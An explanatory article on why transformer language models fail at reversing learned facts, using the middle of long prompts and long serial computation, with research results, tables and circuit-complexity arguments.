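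The proof depends on strong assumptions. It freezes attention, so the name and the relation always count equally. It also represents "wife" as the exact negative of "husband", and "name" as zero. Ma and colleagues justify this by noting that relations between words often correspond to consistent directions in a model's embeddings. But the assumption builds into the model the fact that the two relations are opposites, so the proof doesn't explain how a model would learn this from text.

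They also tried the method on a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion weights, using 100 invented couples. Training on the forward facts alone left its accuracy on reverse questions near zero. Adding the sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help. Accuracy rose to about 50% when they used "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead and repeated each forward fact six times. A similar method worked about equally well for parents and children.

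The successful wording is closer to the reverse question than "A is A" suggests, because it asks who someone's wife is and the answer is Alice. But it refers to Bob only by a description, so the model still has to connect his name to that description. Instead, the model often copied the last name it had read and answered that the wife of Bob is Bob.

Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small and favours solutions with a low nuclear norm. Accuracy rose from 12% at the lowest setting to a peak of 55% at a moderate one, then fell to 33% at the highest. The improvement at moderate settings is some evidence that the mechanism in the proof also operates in a real language model.

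### Training with hidden words

A more direct way to fill the reverse block is to train the model to predict Alice from Bob. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) gave early evidence that this works. GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% right on reversed descriptions of people, while Llama got 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

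In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) treat the failure as part of a more general problem. A network that learns to predict text in one order may not learn to predict it in another, even though a perfect model could do both. They conclude that next-token prediction causes the problem and that larger models don't solve it.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated what hiding words changes. One of their methods uses a network without a causal mask, which fills in hidden words from the text on both sides. The other keeps the causal mask and next-token prediction, but puts a copy of the sentence with some words hidden before the full sentence. To predict a hidden name when it appears in the full sentence, the model has to use the rest of the copy. At test time it sees only the ordinary reverse question. Accuracy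 on reverse questions was as follows:

| Facts | Fill in hidden words | Hidden copy, then full sentence | Either method, but A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

We can't tell from the last two rows which method is better, because the first used BERT, an older model with 340 million weights, and the second used Gemma 3, which has 4 billion weights and was pretrained differently. The final column shows that both methods failed completely when training never hid A, even though the models were still trained to fill in the other words. Seeing text on both sides isn't enough unless the model must sometimes work out A from the rest of the sentence. Ordinary next-token training also stayed near zero, although the training text gave most of the other facts in both directions.

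Coda-Forno and colleagues found little evidence that the successful models had learned one fact that they could use in either direction. They recorded each network's internal state as it answered the forward and reverse questions, and the two states were far apart. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise the change from a fact to its reverse. In Gemma, the classifier couldn't distinguish this change from a change to an unrelated fact, and in BERT it mostly confused it with a change to another fact about the same subject. The models therefore appear to store the two directions separately, although the measurements could have missed a link too complex for a simple classifier to detect.

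### Why diffusion models do better

A masked diffusion model is a language model that writes by filling in hidden words step by step, in any order. It learns by restoring randomly hidden words using the text on both sides. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, and three ordinary models on facts stated in one direction. The table includes a parent–child test and T-REx, a collection of facts about many kinds of relation.

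| Model | Parent–child, reverse | T-REx, forward | T-REx, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 48.3% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 50.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 3.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen 3.5 is a recent reasoning model, so newer training methods don't automatically remove the problem. But the test limited answers to 32 tokens, which left little room for a chain of thought. With more room, a model could perhaps guess candidates and check each one in the direction it knows, for example by recalling who Tom Cruise's mother is. Jeon and colleagues caution that written reasoning helps a model use evidence it already has, but doesn't guarantee it can retrieve a fact from its weights. Guessing and checking would work only if the model produced the right candidate for some other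 reason.

Random hiding only partly explains the advantage of diffusion models. If training hides Alice in "Alice's husband is Bob", the model learns to predict Alice from a name that comes after the gap. In "Bob's wife is ...", that name comes before the gap, so something else must let the model apply what it learned to the new order.

Jeon and colleagues propose that the network stores what Bob implies separately from where Bob stands. In their one-layer model, the support that Bob at position j gives to Alice at position i is

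αᵢⱼ × Y(Alice, Bob)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight between the two positions, and Y(Alice, Bob) corresponds to the husband → wife entry in Ma and colleagues' matrix. Training with Bob on the right of the gap increases this entry, and the model can reuse it when Bob is on the left if it still attends to Bob there. An ordinary model is never trained this way, because the causal mask blocks attention to Bob when the model predicts Alice.

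If this account is right, reversal should be harder when the network adds a position list to each token's embedding, because Bob's contribution then changes with his place in the sentence, than when position affects only the attention weights and the stored entry stays the same. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer diffusion models on invented pairs in ten-token sequences, changing only the position scheme. RoPE, which rotates queries and keys, and ALiBi, which adds a penalty or bonus for distance, leave the stored values unchanged.

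| Position scheme | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Learned list added to each embedding | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

All three models had the same objective and learned the forward facts almost perfectly, so the objective can't explain the differences in the last column. An ordinary one-layer model with a causal mask scored 0% on the reversed facts. A model that ignores order may do worse on tasks where order matters, so the result doesn't show that ALiBi is the best scheme in general.

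This also fits the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found. Hiding Bob trains the wife → husband block, and hiding Alice trains the husband → wife block. A model can therefore answer both questions without combining the two directions into one fact.

### Reversed text and the binding of names

Developers can also keep next-token prediction and reverse some of the text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a model on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping the words in names and other chosen phrases in their original order. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would become something like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is mother's Tom Cruise". This greatly improved accuracy on reversal tasks for the same amount of computation. But Kitouni and colleagues report that reversing tokens isn't a reliable solution.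 The results may differ because reversing individual tokens also scrambles the names, so the model practises predicting strings that never occur in a real question.

All of these remedies give the model some practice at predicting A. People don't seem to need this practice for every fact, because they know, for example, that marriage works in both directions. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested whether standard transformers could learn such a rule from other examples. They gave each person and each relation a single embedding, so the network didn't have to combine the parts of a name to represent a person. Training included both directions for one group of people, but only one direction for another.

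The models ranked the correct reverse answers for the second group highly, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98. Always ranking the correct answer first would score 1, and always ranking it second would score 0.5. Wang and Sun trained for 3 million steps and reported the best score during training, which makes the results look somewhat better than a single final test would. Even so, an ordinary transformer that predicts only in the given direction can learn to reverse facts.

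Wang and Sun think the failure arises when the network has to recognise people by their names. It forms one representation of Bob in its lower layers when it reads "Bob" and another in its upper layers when it is about to write "Bob". Nothing in the architecture ensures that these represent the same person, so the network may not connect what it learns about one with the other. This is a version of the binding problem in cognitive science, which asks how a brain or network combines scattered information into one object.

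Wang and Sun also describe a problem with similar names. Updating what the network stores about one person changes what it stores about another, in proportion to the overlap between the patterns their names activate. If the overlap is half as strong as each pattern's match with itself, half of each update spills over to the other person. A model they designed to predict internal representations instead of names could learn reversal, but it did worse as more people shared a first or last name.

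In Ma and colleagues' 1-billion-weight model, accuracy on reverse questions was nearly 100% when each name was one token long but only 10% when each was three. This fits the binding explanation, though the one-token names were numbers such as "34", which differ from names like "Catalina" in more than length.

### Weighing the explanations

The obstacle seems to be in how the model is trained rather than in left-to-right generation, which Zhu and colleagues blame. Their comparison of question types does show that order matters more than the meaning of the relation. But after training with hidden words, Gemma answered 45% of the reverse questions about celebrities while still writing from left to right. Zhu and colleagues' own models also closed the gap for jobs once they were trained on both orders.

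The training objective explains why ordinary models get no practice at the reverse prediction, but it doesn't prevent them from storing the reverse fact. A model that stored both directions could predict the forward sentences just as well. Ma and colleagues' account of gradient descent explains why the reverse entry still stays empty, and why apparently uninformative statements can help fill it. This is the most exact explanation, but its proof covers only one layer, and the method of using such statements still failed on about half the questions in a small language model.

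Binding addresses the separate question of why examples of other reversible facts don't teach the model a general rule. Wang and Sun's result with single embeddings is good evidence that names are part of the problem. It is hard to reconcile with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models trained on next-token prediction scored near zero on reversal even with invented symbols, though the two experiments used different models and data. The explanations are mostly compatible, and none implies that a transformer with a causal mask can't hold facts in both directions. Reversed text, hidden copies and "A is A" statements all improve reversal without changing the architecture, so the reversal curse is fixable, although no method has fixed it completely for ordinary names.

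### Do people have a reversal curse?

People also find it harder to recall memorised sequences backwards, and most of us recite the alphabet or a poem more slowly that way. Berglund and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which changing the visual layout of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, so the two may rely on different mechanisms. Other primates often fail to reverse an association they learned in one order.

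The comparison with language models is loose, because reciting a list backwards requires keeping track of many items, while naming the director of "A Journey Through Time" requires only one association. Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as extreme as the one in their experiment, where the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space may take a moment to recall her name when asked who was first, but would normally do better than chance.

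## Why is the middle of a long text used worst?

A model that can't recall a fact in reverse can often answer the question once the fact is in its prompt, as GPT-3 did for Berglund and colleagues. In a long prompt, the model also has to find the fact, and its success can depend on where the fact is. Many models from 2023 did best when the fact was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. One explanation for this positional bias is the transformer's architecture and another is the demands of training, and each seems to account for part of the pattern.

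### Moving the answer around

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. The researchers gave each model a question with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were about related subjects. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list. The correct answer stayed the same, so a model that used the whole prompt equally well would be equally accurate at every position.

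GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, produced a U-shaped curve instead, and its accuracy could drop by more than 20%. It answered correctly 88.3% of the time when given only the relevant passage and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy was lower than with none when the relevant passage was in the worst position. A version built for longer prompts had an almost identical curve.

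Related passages might distract the models, so Liu and colleagues also ran a test without natural language. They gave the models a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one identifier. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair appeared in the list. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B, an open model, again did worst when the pair was in the middle.

In both tests, the question came after the material, so the causal mask kept the models from taking the question into account while they processed the passages or pairs. When the researchers put the question before the pairs as well as after them, every model became nearly perfect. With 300 pairs, the worst-case accuracy of the long-prompt version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 45.6% to 100%. The same change hardly affected the curve for the Wikipedia passages, so the late question explains only part of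 the problem.

Liu and colleagues also tested Flan-UL2, which reads its input with an encoder that has no causal mask. Its accuracy differed by only 1.9 percentage points between the best and worst positions when the prompt fit within the 2,048 tokens used in training. With longer prompts, its accuracy also dropped when the relevant information was in the middle. The mask therefore can't be the whole cause of the dip, and training on long texts seems to matter as well.

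The Llama 2 models all have a causal mask. The two larger ones showed a U-shaped curve, using information at the start and end of the text better than information in the middle. The smallest, with 7 billion weights, did better only with information at the end.

### Newer models

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and the shape of the curve has changed too. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, placed facts at different positions in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text near the end and struggled with the middle and earlier parts. Some, such as Llama 3, still tended to favour the beginning. But in the longest prompts, models often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the very start.

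In a related experiment, Cobbina and Zhou (*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, 2025) gave ten open models five solved examples with each problem and moved the same block of examples to different places in the prompt. When a small model sorted news stories by topic, moving the block changed up to 45.5% of its answers. Larger models were generally less sensitive to the block's position.

The best place for the examples also varied. On school mathematics problems, moving them from the start of the prompt to after the question cut the share of improved answers from 42% to 11% in a small Llama 3 model, but raised it from 21.5% to 88% in the largest. Both models have a causal mask, so the mask alone doesn't determine which end of the prompt works better. Cobbina and Zhou didn't hide facts in the middle of long texts, so their results don't measure how deep the dip is in current models.

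### Averages of averages

The architectural explanation starts with an untrained network. Its weights are random, so on average no query matches one key better than another. Attention at position i therefore gives each of the i available positions a weight of about 1/i, roughly averaging everything up to that point.

Suppose a text has three tokens with the values a, b and c. Leaving out everything except attention, the first layer produces

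position 1: a

position 2: (a + b)/2

position 3: (a + b + c)/3

The second layer averages these results in the same way. At position 3, which has to predict the next token, we get

⅓ · [a + (a + b)/2 + (a + b + c)/3] = (11a + 5b + 2c)/18

The first token now has more than half of the influence, although each layer treated all available positions equally. This happens because the first token is part of every average, while c is part of only the last one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the first token's advantage with a graph in which information can travel from that token to every other position.

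A real transformer also has residual connections. Suppose that, because of them, each layer keeps half of a position's old value and takes the other half from the average. The first layer then gives a at position 1, (a + 3b)/4 at position 2 and (a + b + 4c)/6 at position 3. After the second layer, the shares at the last position are as follows:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
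| Averaging alone | 11/18 (61%) | 5/18 (28%) | 2/18 (11%) |
| Half averaging, half residual | 23/72 (32%) | 17/72 (24%) | 32/72 (44%) |

With the residual path, the last token has the most influence and the middle token the least. This U-shaped pattern appears without any training or information about what the tokens mean.

### Chowdhury's formula

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extends this calculation to networks of any depth and very long texts. Let x be a token's place in the text, from just above 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let H be the number of layers. With averaging alone, the influence of the text around x on the last position is

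ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

A single layer gives 1 everywhere, so there is no bias. Two layers give ln(1/x), which is 4.6 at 1% of the way into the text, 0.69 halfway through and 0 at the end. The curve gets steeper with each additional layer.

With residual connections, let α be the share that each layer takes from the average. The formula becomes

ρ(x) = (1−α)^H · δ(1−x) + Σᵣ C(H, r) · αʳ · (1−α)^(H−r) · (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r−1)!

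where r runs from 1 to H. The sum covers every route by which information can reach the last position. On each route, it moves by attention in r of the layers and stays where it is in the others, and C(H, r) counts the ways to choose those r layers. The first term is a spike at the last token, which can reach the output through the residual connections alone.

Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, using random weights and texts of 2,048 tokens. He calculated how strongly the output at the last position responded to a tiny change in each input token. The measured curve had nearly the same shape as the predicted one, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

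He then repeated the measurement on the trained version of the model. The most influential position had about 100 times as much influence as the least influential one before training, and about 1,000 times as much afterwards. Training also added spikes in influence where one document ended and another began, and spread the influence of the last token over roughly the final 10–15% of the text. Influence remained low in the middle.

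Chowdhury cautions that this kind of influence differs from retrieval accuracy. A token can have little influence on average and still determine the answer when a question asks about it. If you ask for one of 300 identifiers, a good model's answer should not depend on the other 299.

The formula also doesn't quite produce a U. Influence falls from the first token to the next to last, where it is lowest, and then jumps at the last token. The three-token example doesn't show this because its middle token is also the next to last. With four tokens, two layers and the same half-and-half mixing, the shares are 49/192, 37/192, 31/192 and 75/192. In the tests of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy recovered over a broad stretch near the end of the prompt.

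### Deep networks and position encodings

The half-and-half rule fails in a deep network. Under that rule, the direct path from the last token would keep only (1/2)²⁴ of its value after 24 layers, about one part in 17 million, and nearly all the influence would be near the start.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, had proved a general version of this collapse for attention-only networks. If the network's weights stay within bounds, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text's content. This happens because the formula that turns attention scores into weights gives every available position a weight above zero, so each layer passes on a little more of the first token. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

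Deep models in use don't collapse like this. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) explain why by letting the amount of mixing vary between layers. They prove that, in a network with infinitely many layers, later tokens keep some influence if the layers' mixing shares add up to a finite number, but the first token takes over if the sum grows without limit, as it does when every layer's share is half.

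They then measured the mixing shares in trained models, including versions of Qwen3 and Falcon, and used them to predict the influence of each position. They scored each prediction by how far influence would have to move, on average, to match the measured curve. Across 30 combinations of models and texts, this distance was 9% of the text's length, compared with 62% for attention alone and 60% for half-and-half mixing. They also changed the strength of attention in six models. The theory correctly predicted which way influence would shift in all 24 comparisons, which is good evidence that residual connections help produce the curve.

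But the theory uses mixing shares taken from trained models, so it doesn't explain why training produces those values. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave the connection between influence and retrieval accuracy to future work.

Position schemes, which researchers also call position encodings, can add to the bias towards the end. ALiBi does this openly through its penalty for distance, which grows by m with every token:

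score = qᵢ · kⱼ − m(i − j)

If m is 0.1, a token 20 places back gets e⁻², or about 14%, of the weight of the current token when both match the query equally well. RoPE has a less direct effect. It rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to their position. If a pair is the same in the query and the key, it contributes cos((i − j)θ) to the score, where θ is the angle it rotates per position. Different pairs rotate at different speeds, so at long distances their contributions partly cancel and the total tends to fall.

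Rotation makes no difference in an untrained network, because a random direction is still random after rotation. Chowdhury found almost the same curve with and without RoPE. This may not hold for a trained model, whose queries and keys are no longer random, so it doesn't establish his conclusion that adjusting RoPE treats only a symptom. He also describes work by Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues (2024), who subtracted the purely positional part of a model's attention and made the model much better at using the middle of a text.

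### Training models to memorise lists

The other explanation is that models learn the bias because of what their training asks them to retrieve. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, a different paper with the same main title, tested this with tasks that psychologists use to study human memory. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion weights from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. The models had to do one of three things:

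- recall the whole list in any order;
- recall the last one to seven items, with the number changing from trial to trial;
- do both.

Models trained to recall the whole list got nearly every item right, so their accuracy varied little with position. But they strongly tended to start with the first item and continue in order, although any order counted as correct. Models trained to recall the last few items were better at items nearer the end. When the two GPT-2 models learned both tasks, their accuracy on the whole list was U-shaped: they recalled the middle items worst. The Llama model still recalled almost everything, but it now sometimes started at the end of the list instead of the beginning.

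Practice explains why the models favoured the end. If all seven lengths are equally likely, the short task requires the last item every time but the seventh from the end only one time in seven. Practice doesn't explain the early side of the U, because neither task requires early items more often than middle ones.

Salvatore and colleagues therefore looked for a cause in the architecture. They trained two other kinds of network to recall the whole list. A recurrent network, which reads items one at a time and keeps a running summary, was also best at the beginning of the list and usually started there. T5, whose encoder reads the list without a causal mask, did about equally well at every position and was equally likely to start anywhere.

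T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than the mask, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. The recurrent network also doesn't fit the architectural explanation well, because Chowdhury's averages come from stacked layers of masked attention, which a recurrent network doesn't have. Something more general about processing a list in order seems to favour the beginning. It may be easier to avoid skipping or repeating items if you start at one end and work forwards.

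The researchers also trained the models to fill in missing parts of a sequence, which is closer to predicting text. The GPT-2 models again produced a clear U when training mixed the two demands, while the Llama model produced a much weaker one. But this doesn't prove that ordinary text makes the same demands. Liu and colleagues guess that it might, because the next word in most text depends mainly on nearby words, while an answer on a website such as Stack Overflow also depends on a question further up the page.

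### Attention sinks

In many trained models, some attention heads give most of their weight to the first token, even when that token means very little. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing the usual weighting formula with one that allows weights of zero made sinks weaker.

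Salvatore and colleagues measure a sink by the average weight that a token receives from itself and all later positions:

sink score of token k = average of αᵢₖ over i = k, …, T

where T is the length of the text. Chowdhury argues that the causal mask is the true origin of attention sinks, but this seems too strong. In an untrained network with 64 tokens, the first token's score would be (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64)/64, or about 0.07. Salvatore and colleagues looked for scores above 0.8. Training must therefore produce most of the effect, although the mask makes the first token a convenient choice because every position can attend to it.

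A sink doesn't necessarily help a model remember the start of a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so its representation carries no information about the words that follow. To test whether sinks affect recall, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the attention layers that contained them. Models trained to recall the whole list got worse at every position, usually with the largest drop at the first item. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks no longer showed a U-shaped recall curve. Recall of the last few items hardly changed.

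Sinks seem to help these small models retrieve a list as a whole. Disrupting whole layers is a crude method that might damage recall whatever the layers do, but the models could still recall recent items, and disrupting attention to other positions affected only the items nearby. The results are weaker evidence about large models trained on ordinary text.

### Do people have the same curve?

People who hear a list of words and then repeat them in any order also recall the first and last words best, a pattern psychologists call the serial-position effect. Liu and colleagues find the resemblance a little surprising, because attention can in principle retrieve any token in the prompt, while a person who has heard a list can't go back to it.

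Salvatore and colleagues suggest that people and models behave alike because they have adapted to similar demands. They rely on Anderson's rational analysis of memory to explain the bias towards recent items. They also cite a theoretical analysis that found that starting from the beginning is the best strategy for recalling a whole list.

The resemblance is mostly a reason to be cautious with Simon's argument. People don't have causal masks or residual connections, so a U-shaped curve by itself is weak evidence that a system has them. Better evidence comes from experiments that change one part of a network, such as those in which Herasimchyk and colleagues varied the strength of attention.

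### How the two explanations fit together

These explanations mostly concern different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. explain how much each position influences the output, while Salvatore et al. explain which positions a model learns to retrieve well. A network may start with a bias towards both ends of the text, and training may then strengthen or weaken it.

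They disagree about how hard the bias is to overcome. Chowdhury says it can be overcome, but that the architecture makes exact retrieval from the middle very difficult under ordinary training. He argues that tokens with little influence also produce weak training signals, so the network is slow to learn to use them. As evidence, he took an untrained Qwen2 model and trained it for 100 steps on 50 documents, and the influence of the middle fell further relative to that of the end. That is very little training, however, and he measured influence rather than accuracy.

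These results suggest that training can remove the dip in accuracy, at least for simple retrieval at the lengths tested. The Llama model that learned both list tasks recalled almost all of the 64 items, even though it has a causal mask and residual connections. Claude 1.3 found identifiers equally well anywhere in a list of 300 pairs.

Salvatore and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they call the U an optimal adaptation. A model that recalled every item would have scored higher on both tasks, and the Llama model recalled nearly every item. They never calculated the best possible performance for a network as limited as GPT-2, so we don't know whether its U is optimal or just a result of imperfect learning. The demand for recent items explains the right side of the curve well, but to explain the left side we also need some fact about how the network processes a list.

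### When different texts become identical

Long texts can cause another problem, which has more to do with their length than with a fact's position. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that a transformer's representations of the last token can become nearly the same for certain different texts. Federico Barbero and colleagues analysed this in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) and linked it to the limited precision of the numbers in a network.

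Plain averaging is enough to show how it happens. Suppose a text consists of 100 ones followed by a zero, and another has 101 ones followed by a zero. At the last position, the averages are

100/101 ≈ 0.99010

101/102 ≈ 0.99020

Many language models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring values just below 1 are 1/256 apart. Both averages round to 253/256, or about 0.988. If the last position received only this number, no later layer could distinguish the two texts, and the model would have to give the same count of ones for both.

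A real network can avoid this in simple cases, because it has many attention heads, gives tokens unequal weights and has information about their positions. More precise numbers also help, but they only delay the problem until the text is longer. With n ones, the difference between the two averages is roughly 1/n², so some neighbouring counts become identical at around 16 ones in the 16-bit format and around 4,000 in a 32-bit one.

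## How many steps can a model compute before it must write something down?

A model can find everything it needs in a short prompt and still get the answer wrong, because some answers take many steps that each depend on the one before. The layers run once for each new token, so a question with fifty such steps gets no more layers per token than "What is the capital of France?" Of the four failures, this one is most plausibly an architectural limit, because a theorem supports it. But the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, and real models fail on problems with fewer than ten steps.

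### The longest path through the layers

Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers. A longer prompt therefore adds more computation in parallel, but the longest sequence of dependent steps is still one step per layer.

A layer is a vague unit, since attention involves much more than one multiplication. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead break the network into operations on at most two numbers and count the longest chain. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, they get an upper bound of

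4,370 + 8 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. This comes to 4,490 steps at the model's maximum length, and doubling the length of a prompt adds only eight. The bound for the largest Gemma 3 model is 11,662. These are steps of elementary arithmetic, so we can't read them as steps of reasoning. Still, the bound hardly changes with the length of the question and doesn't change at all with its difficulty.

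### Five cups and eight swaps

Suppose cups A to E stand in places 1 to 5, and someone swaps the cups in these places: 1↔2, 2↔3, 4↔5, 1↔4, 3↔5, 2↔4, 1↔5 and 2↔3. Most people would find the final order by working through the swaps one at a time, which gives BACDE, BCADE, BCAED, ECABD, ECDBA, EBDCA, ABDCE and finally ADBCE. This takes eight rounds, and each must finish before the next can start.

Four people working together could do it in three rounds. In the first round, each person takes two neighbouring swaps and works out their joint effect, without knowing where any cup is. They write it as five digits, which give the old place of the cup that ends up in place 1, place 2 and so on. In the later rounds, they combine these results in pairs:

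| Round | Results |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23145, 52314, 14523, 53241 |
| 2 | 53124, 35421 |
| 3 | 14235 |

To combine 23145 with 52314, they use each digit of 52314 to look up a digit of 23145 by position. The 5 selects the fifth digit, 5, and the 2 selects the second digit, 3. Continuing this way gives 53124. In letters this is ECABD, the order after four swaps. The final result, 14235, is ADBCE.

The method works because grouping the swaps differently doesn't change the result, as long as they stay in order. Combining n swaps takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a thousand swaps need ten rounds and a million need twenty. The method suits a transformer well because each layer processes all positions at the same time. But the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed.

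### Threshold circuits of constant depth

Using circuit complexity theory, *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that even a cleverer method would let a transformer track the cups through any number of swaps in a fixed number of rounds.

In this theory, a circuit is a set of simple gates connected by wires that never form a loop. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and tests whether at least k of them, or at most k of them, are 1. For example, the gate for "at most 3" outputs 0 when it receives 110011, which has four ones. A single threshold gate can compute the majority of a million votes.

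TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits can solve, using a separate circuit for each input length. The same depth limit applies to all the circuits, and the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. In the version that Merrill and Sabharwal use, one simple program must be able to produce all the circuits. Without this requirement, the circuits could have the answers to problems that no program can solve built into them.

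Their theorem concerns a transformer with d layers that reads n tokens and stores every value in c · log₂ n bits, for some constant c. They prove that a threshold circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2a) · d

computes the same output, where a is the constant depth needed to add up n such values. The length n doesn't appear in the formula, so everything this transformer can compute in one forward pass is in TC⁰.

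The proof replaces the parts of the network with lookup tables. A value with c · log₂ n bits has at most n^c possible settings, so a table for any function of it has a manageable number of rows, and a circuit of depth 3 can look up the right row. With c = 2 and n = 1,000 tokens, the table has a million rows. If each value could have n bits, the table would need 2ⁿ rows, which is far too many.

To reproduce attention, the circuit looks up how well each pair of positions matches, adds the scores, looks up each position's weighted value, and adds again. A final lookup covers the feedforward network and the residual connection. These three lookups and two additions give each layer a depth of 9 + 2a. The circuit processes all positions in parallel, so only the number of layers adds depth. Looking up the embeddings adds the remaining 3.

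With logarithmic precision, a value can point to any position in the text but can't store the whole text. Pointing to one of a thousand tokens takes about ten bits, and the 16-bit numbers in many models have a similar capacity. Some earlier proofs showed that transformers can compute anything a computer can, but only with infinitely precise numbers. The bound doesn't depend on precision being exactly logarithmic, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond what is practical.

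### Why five cups are harder than four

The pairing method shows that tracking the cups belongs to another class, NC¹, which contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the length of the input. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that every problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, so tracking five objects through such a sequence is as hard as any problem in the class. If a constant-depth threshold circuit could track five cups through any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same class.

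Most complexity theorists think the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one forward pass, however it is trained. If the two classes are the same, the theorem places no limit on this task.

Tracking five cups takes little memory, since their 120 possible orders fit in seven bits. With four cups, constant-depth threshold circuits can track any number of swaps, because rearrangements of four objects have a simpler mathematical structure that allows more of the work to run in parallel. The amount to remember therefore doesn't explain why the boundary falls between four and five cups.

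### What writing things down changes

The theorem covers only what a model computes before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their assumptions exclude a model that reads its own earlier output. Such a model can track the cups by writing BACDE after the first swap, BCADE after the second, and so on. Each forward pass then only has to read the latest order and apply one more swap.

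Guhao Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that written steps help in this way with arithmetic and systems of equations. If a similar conjecture holds, the size of a limited-depth transformer that must answer at once has to grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's length. A transformer of constant size can solve the same problems by writing out its steps.

What a model can compute also depends on how many steps it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) found that, for an input of length n, a number of steps proportional to log n adds little, while a number proportional to n lets the model solve more sequential problems. Later work showed that logarithmically many steps don't take the model beyond TC⁰ at all, because such a short chain has few possible versions. If a model writes ten steps and each is a 0 or a 1, there are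 only 1,024 chains it could write. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every step is what the model would have written.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that writing T steps raises the number of serial computations a transformer can perform from its number of layers to about T. If T can grow polynomially with the input length, a transformer can compute anything that a polynomial-size circuit can. They also trained transformers on three tasks thought to be inherently serial. Without written steps, the transformers needed many layers or failed completely.

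These results concern what some setting of the weights can do. They don't guarantee that a trained model will choose useful steps or carry them out correctly, or that the steps will be efficient. For a thousand swaps, the straightforward chain has a thousand entries, while the pairing method needs only ten rounds.

### How long is "long enough"?

Since the theorem covers arbitrarily long inputs, Merrill and Sabharwal warned that transformers might still solve the same problems on short ones. They worked out how long those inputs could be in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). Their main result concerns regular languages, which are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Tracking five cups is an example, with one state for each of the 120 orders. For any regular language, a transformer with

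4 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers can handle inputs of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up. It works much like the four people with the cups, by combining neighbouring results in pairs.

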